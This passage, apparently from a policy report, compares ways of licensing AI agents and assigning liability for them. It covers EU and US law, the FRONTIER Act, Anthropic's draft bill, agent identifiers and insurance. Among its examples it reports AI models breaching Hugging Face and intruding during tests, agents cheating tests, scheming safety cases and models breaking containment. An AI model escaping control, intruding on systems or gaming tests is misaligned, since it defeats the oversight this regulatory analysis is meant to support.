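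With that condition, advance approval is reasonable for a new model that does the same job, with the same tools, behind safeguards that don't depend on the model. The boiler agent without payments nearly fits this description, once the company has dealt with the risk of an update that turns off the heating in January. Adding access to payments should require a new application, because it creates new ways to do harm. An agent that can install its own tools and take on any job its user gives it has no fixed limits for a plan to rely on, so the regulator would be approving the developer's judgement about each new model.

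## Who could license AI agents, and who would be held responsible?

When an agent can install its own tools and take on any job, a regulator has little to approve except the people behind it. The regulator could license the company that trained the model, as Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses the company that runs a reactor. It could also license the model itself, the business that deploys the agent, or only the uses dangerous enough to need permission.

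Suppose the boiler company's agent releases a bad update in January that turns off the heating in 50,000 homes, and an elderly customer dies.

| What the regulator licenses | Who answers for the death | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The company that trained the model | It didn't choose the agent's tools or permissions and has never seen the boilers |
| The model | The same company, for faults in the approved version | New versions come out every few months, and tests of a general model reveal little about boilers |
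| The business that deploys the agent | The boiler company | It can't examine how the developer trained the model, and a regulator might have thousands of such businesses to check |
| The use, such as changing heating controls remotely | Whoever holds the permit, here the boiler company | Someone has to list the dangerous uses in advance, and a general agent can drift from an unlisted use into a listed one |

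A developer's licence suits dangers the model poses wherever it runs, such as help with building a weapon. The boiler company is better placed to prevent a heating failure, because it decides how many homes receive an update at once. A regulator worried about both would need two kinds of licence.

### When no single company is in control

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, one named entity is responsible for how a vehicle drives, including after updates. This is workable because the entity can normally see what its vehicles do and correct all of them. Control of an AI agent, however, is often divided. The boiler company might rent a model from one firm, buy the surrounding software from a second and install a free tool that a stranger published. If the tool misreports a temperature and the model relies on the reading, each supplier can blame another.

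A law could make the deploying business compensate the victim and let it recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault, as British motor insurers do after a crash involving a self-driving car. The victim then has one company to pursue. But a small deployer's contract with a large AI developer may rule out any recovery.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly achieves this. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person can claim from the maker of the finished product or of a defective component without proving negligence, and a company that substantially alters a product counts as its maker. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not money an agent wastes. Other liability rules vary by country. Italy, for instance, issued a decree in September on the AI Act's liability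 provisions, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

Models that anyone can download are harder to regulate. Once a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, it can't recall the copies, correct them or see what people do with them. Revoking the developer's licence would stop only future releases. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who retrains a model becomes responsible for the new version only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Making a model stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less. A regulator therefore has to resolve its safety concerns before a downloadable model is released, or else rely on controlling which businesses use the model and what they use it for.

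### What European law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose model without a licence or other approval from the Commission, but it must document the model and give information to companies that build on it. If the model poses "systemic risk", which is presumed when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Separate rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, put duties on both the supplier of an AI system and the business that uses it.

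The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter asks for something close to a safety case. The developer gives the AI Office a report that justifies why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Safety engineers would call those conditions defeaters. But the developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to accept the report, even if the argument in it is weak.

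The first serious test of these powers concerns models that escaped during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed the intrusions by Claude described earlier. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

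The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, European law has a gap that nuclear licensing doesn't, because a reactor operator needs ONR's permission before the first chain reaction, which happens before the plant sells any electricity.

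### American law: state reports and federal improvisation

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois's legislature has gone further with SB 315, whose requirement for independent audits sets it apart from the other two, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

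None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. They make it easier to catch a company breaking its promises, but let the company decide what to promise.

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, ArcaMax reported. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails, and on the 29th the heads of the largest AI companies signed a safety accord with Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October, the White House set up a task force to assess AI's risks within 120 days, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents (Lau,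 Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

In mid-2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to block access for every user. LawAI, a legal research institute, called this a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that it showed the need for legislation. Applicants for a nuclear licence know what they have to prove, but in this case the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the government had given no public explanation.

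### Who must prove what before the government can block a model?

The main AI bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July with four colleagues (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

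The bill would license reviewers, not AI developers. A large developer would have to register and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, but the Commerce Department could not refuse registration on safety grounds. The largest of these developers would also have to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer was reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

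"Acceptable" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is easier to meet than ALARP. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $100 billion, its catastrophic risk is an expected loss of $5 billion, and a $10 million precaution would halve that risk. The model would pass the bill's test without the precaution, but ALARP would require the developer to take it.

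Commerce could block a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, has a similar threshold, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The two bills differ in who decides and on what evidence.

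| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| What Commerce must show first | For a temporary order, a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A detailed case that persuades the court |
| How the developer can object | A hearing at Commerce, which must show "adequate evidence"; later, a court can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful | In court, before any order; the judge gives no deference to Commerce or the evaluators |
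| How long a block lasts | Up to 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal | As the court decides |
| Who reviews the developer | Organisations that Commerce licenses | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves |

The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose half the experts think a model could escape its developer's control next week and half don't. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could block the model that day, and a court would probably uphold a carefully reasoned final order even if the judge would have decided differently. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until a judge was convinced.

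Under Anthropic's draft bill, a court deciding whether to block a model would also have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public (Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objects that the court wouldn't have to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim does rate the draft above its rival, the FRONTIER Act, on security, on models that break out of containment and on AI that automates AI research. The FRONTIER Act may improve on containment, since one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on it after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

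Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved, since the government took its models offline without publicly explaining why. The House bill addresses this differently, by requiring the Secretary to give written reasons and barring any other official, including the President, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That is a real protection, although the Secretary would also run the first hearing on the Secretary's own order.

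Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 and RAISE. Anthropic's bill would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Under both bills, the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, so the model stays on sale if nobody knows whether it is safe. In a safety case regime, the company has to prove that its system is safe before it gets permission. An order under the House bill would extend to modified versions of a blocked model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

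### Finding out whose agent it was

A supplier that receives a fraudulent order from an unknown agent can't tell which company is legally responsible. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, similar to a number plate, linked to information such as who operates it and what incidents it has been involved in. A bank or website could then refuse to deal with agents without an identifier.

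An identifier doesn't establish what the agent may do. South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), propose adding a digitally signed record of the authority that a person or company has given it. It might work like this for the boiler company:

1. The company proves its identity, and the agent receives a credential of its own.
2. A manager signs a record that this agent may buy parts from three suppliers, for up to £200 an order, until 31 March.
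3. The agent sends the record with each order, and the supplier's computer checks the signature and the limits.
4. If the agent passes the job to another agent, it can hand on the same authority or less, but never more.

If the agent tries to order £5,000 of parts, over its spending limit, the supplier's system rejects the order. If a supplier accepts it anyway, both companies can see from the record who ignored the limit. The record wouldn't show that a £150 valve was the wrong type for the boiler. Thieves can also steal credentials, and someone who uses a downloaded model for fraud won't register it.

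Payment companies have the most immediate reason to adopt such records, because they have to settle disputes over who authorised a purchase. In September 2025, Google published its Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed "mandates" to record what a customer has allowed an agent to buy. Visa and Mastercard have launched their own schemes. SB 53, RAISE and the House bill don't require agents to carry identifiers.

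### Certificates and insurance

Companies can already get certificates for how they manage AI, under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Like a railway's safety certificate, this certificate applies to the organisation's procedures, not to whether a particular system works. A newer standard, AIUC-1, is for agents themselves. The start-up behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines certification with insurance, so an agent has to pass tests before its operator can get cover.

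An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so it has more reason to read a safety case closely than a consultant who is paid either way. British law already requires nuclear operators to have cover. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few so far for AI agents. Agents built on the same model can also fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a £1 million claim. If the failures are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never face more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same model and always fail together, it pays nothing in most years and £1 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average is £10 million a year in both cases, but a £1 billion payout would bankrupt a small insurer.

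Some insurers would rather not cover AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A law requiring insurance could therefore effectively ban some agents until insurers were willing to cover them. It would also do little about the worst catastrophes, which could cost more than any insurer or developer could pay.

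### Are there enough reviewers?

The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case took about four person-months for one argument about one model. If six developers each released a major model every two months, roughly as often as Anthropic has been releasing new versions of Opus, reviewing one such argument per release would take 144 person-months a year, or 12 full-time reviewers. Reviewing four arguments per model would take 48 reviewers. A government could afford that, but it would compete for staff with the companies it inspects. The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they deal with every part of the AI Act, and many are not technical specialists.

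Licensing every business that deploys an agent would take far more people. The 178 NHS organisations in the earlier survey reported 14,747 deployments of digital products. If each review took one person-month, reviewing the safety cases for these deployments alone would occupy more than 1,200 people for a year. A regulator could license a few developers individually, but it would have to limit individual licences for deployers to the most dangerous uses and set standard conditions for the rest.

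The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the work to private reviewers, and developers would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether there were enough reviewers. But three new models could come out between a reviewer's six-monthly reports. If the reviewer decided that a change had invalidated an earlier finding, it would have to send a supplementary report within seven days, so the timing of that report would depend largely on how quickly the reviewer noticed the problem.

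AI might make up for some of the shortage of people. In Vaid's experiments with teams of programming agents, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. But code that cheats a test is easier to recognise than a danger that a safety case never mentions. A regulator that used the same model to review every safety case might also miss the same kind of danger in all of them.

A regulator could use AI more safely for work that a person can check. A model could look for test results from the wrong version of a system, or search millions of transcripts for signs of a break-in, as Anthropic did. The reviewer would still have to decide whether the safety case's argument was good enough, and be wary of using a model made by the company under review.

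### Industry influence, small firms and foreign rivals

The House bill grew out of a longer draft that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Three objections would apply to almost any licensing scheme.

One concern is that the industry could control its own reviewers. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that auditors under such rules would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To address this, the House bill would require reviewers to prove their independence before the Commerce Department licensed them. The department would revoke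 a reviewer's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the reviewer had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

This would discourage careless approvals only if mistakes were discovered, and many might not be, because a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe will usually cause none. The developer would also still choose its reviewer. If the regulator appointed the reviewer and billed the developer, the reviewer would have less reason to favor the developer.

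Small firms may be unable to afford a process that large ones can. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, the bill's sponsors reply that its requirements depend on the developer's size. Only a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed reviewer.

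That protects small firms, but it also exempts some large ones. A company with no revenue yet could spend $20 billion of investors' money on a model as capable as any in the world and avoid even the annual audit that applies to developers with $50 million in revenue. Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The computing-power threshold can also miss capable models, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable ones with less computing power. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the danger better, although someone would have to test the model to find out whether the rules applied.

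One objection to licensing is that a country which makes its developers wait for permission will fall behind one that doesn't. A licence would cause more delay than either American bill, since neither requires a reviewer's approval before release. The usual reply is that the same rules can apply to everyone who sells in the country. The AI Act does this, so an American or Chinese company that offers a model in Europe has the same duties as a French one. Twenty governments and the EU also adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September, though a call is much weaker than the treaties that let countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

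Rules on sales can't stop someone from downloading a foreign model and running it at home, and they don't remove the incentive to develop models in the country with the least demanding rules. But if the boiler company uses a foreign model, the regulator still has authority over the company and can require a safety case for the agent that controls the boilers, whoever trained the model. If the foreign developer won't provide the evidence, the boiler company has to find another model or do without.
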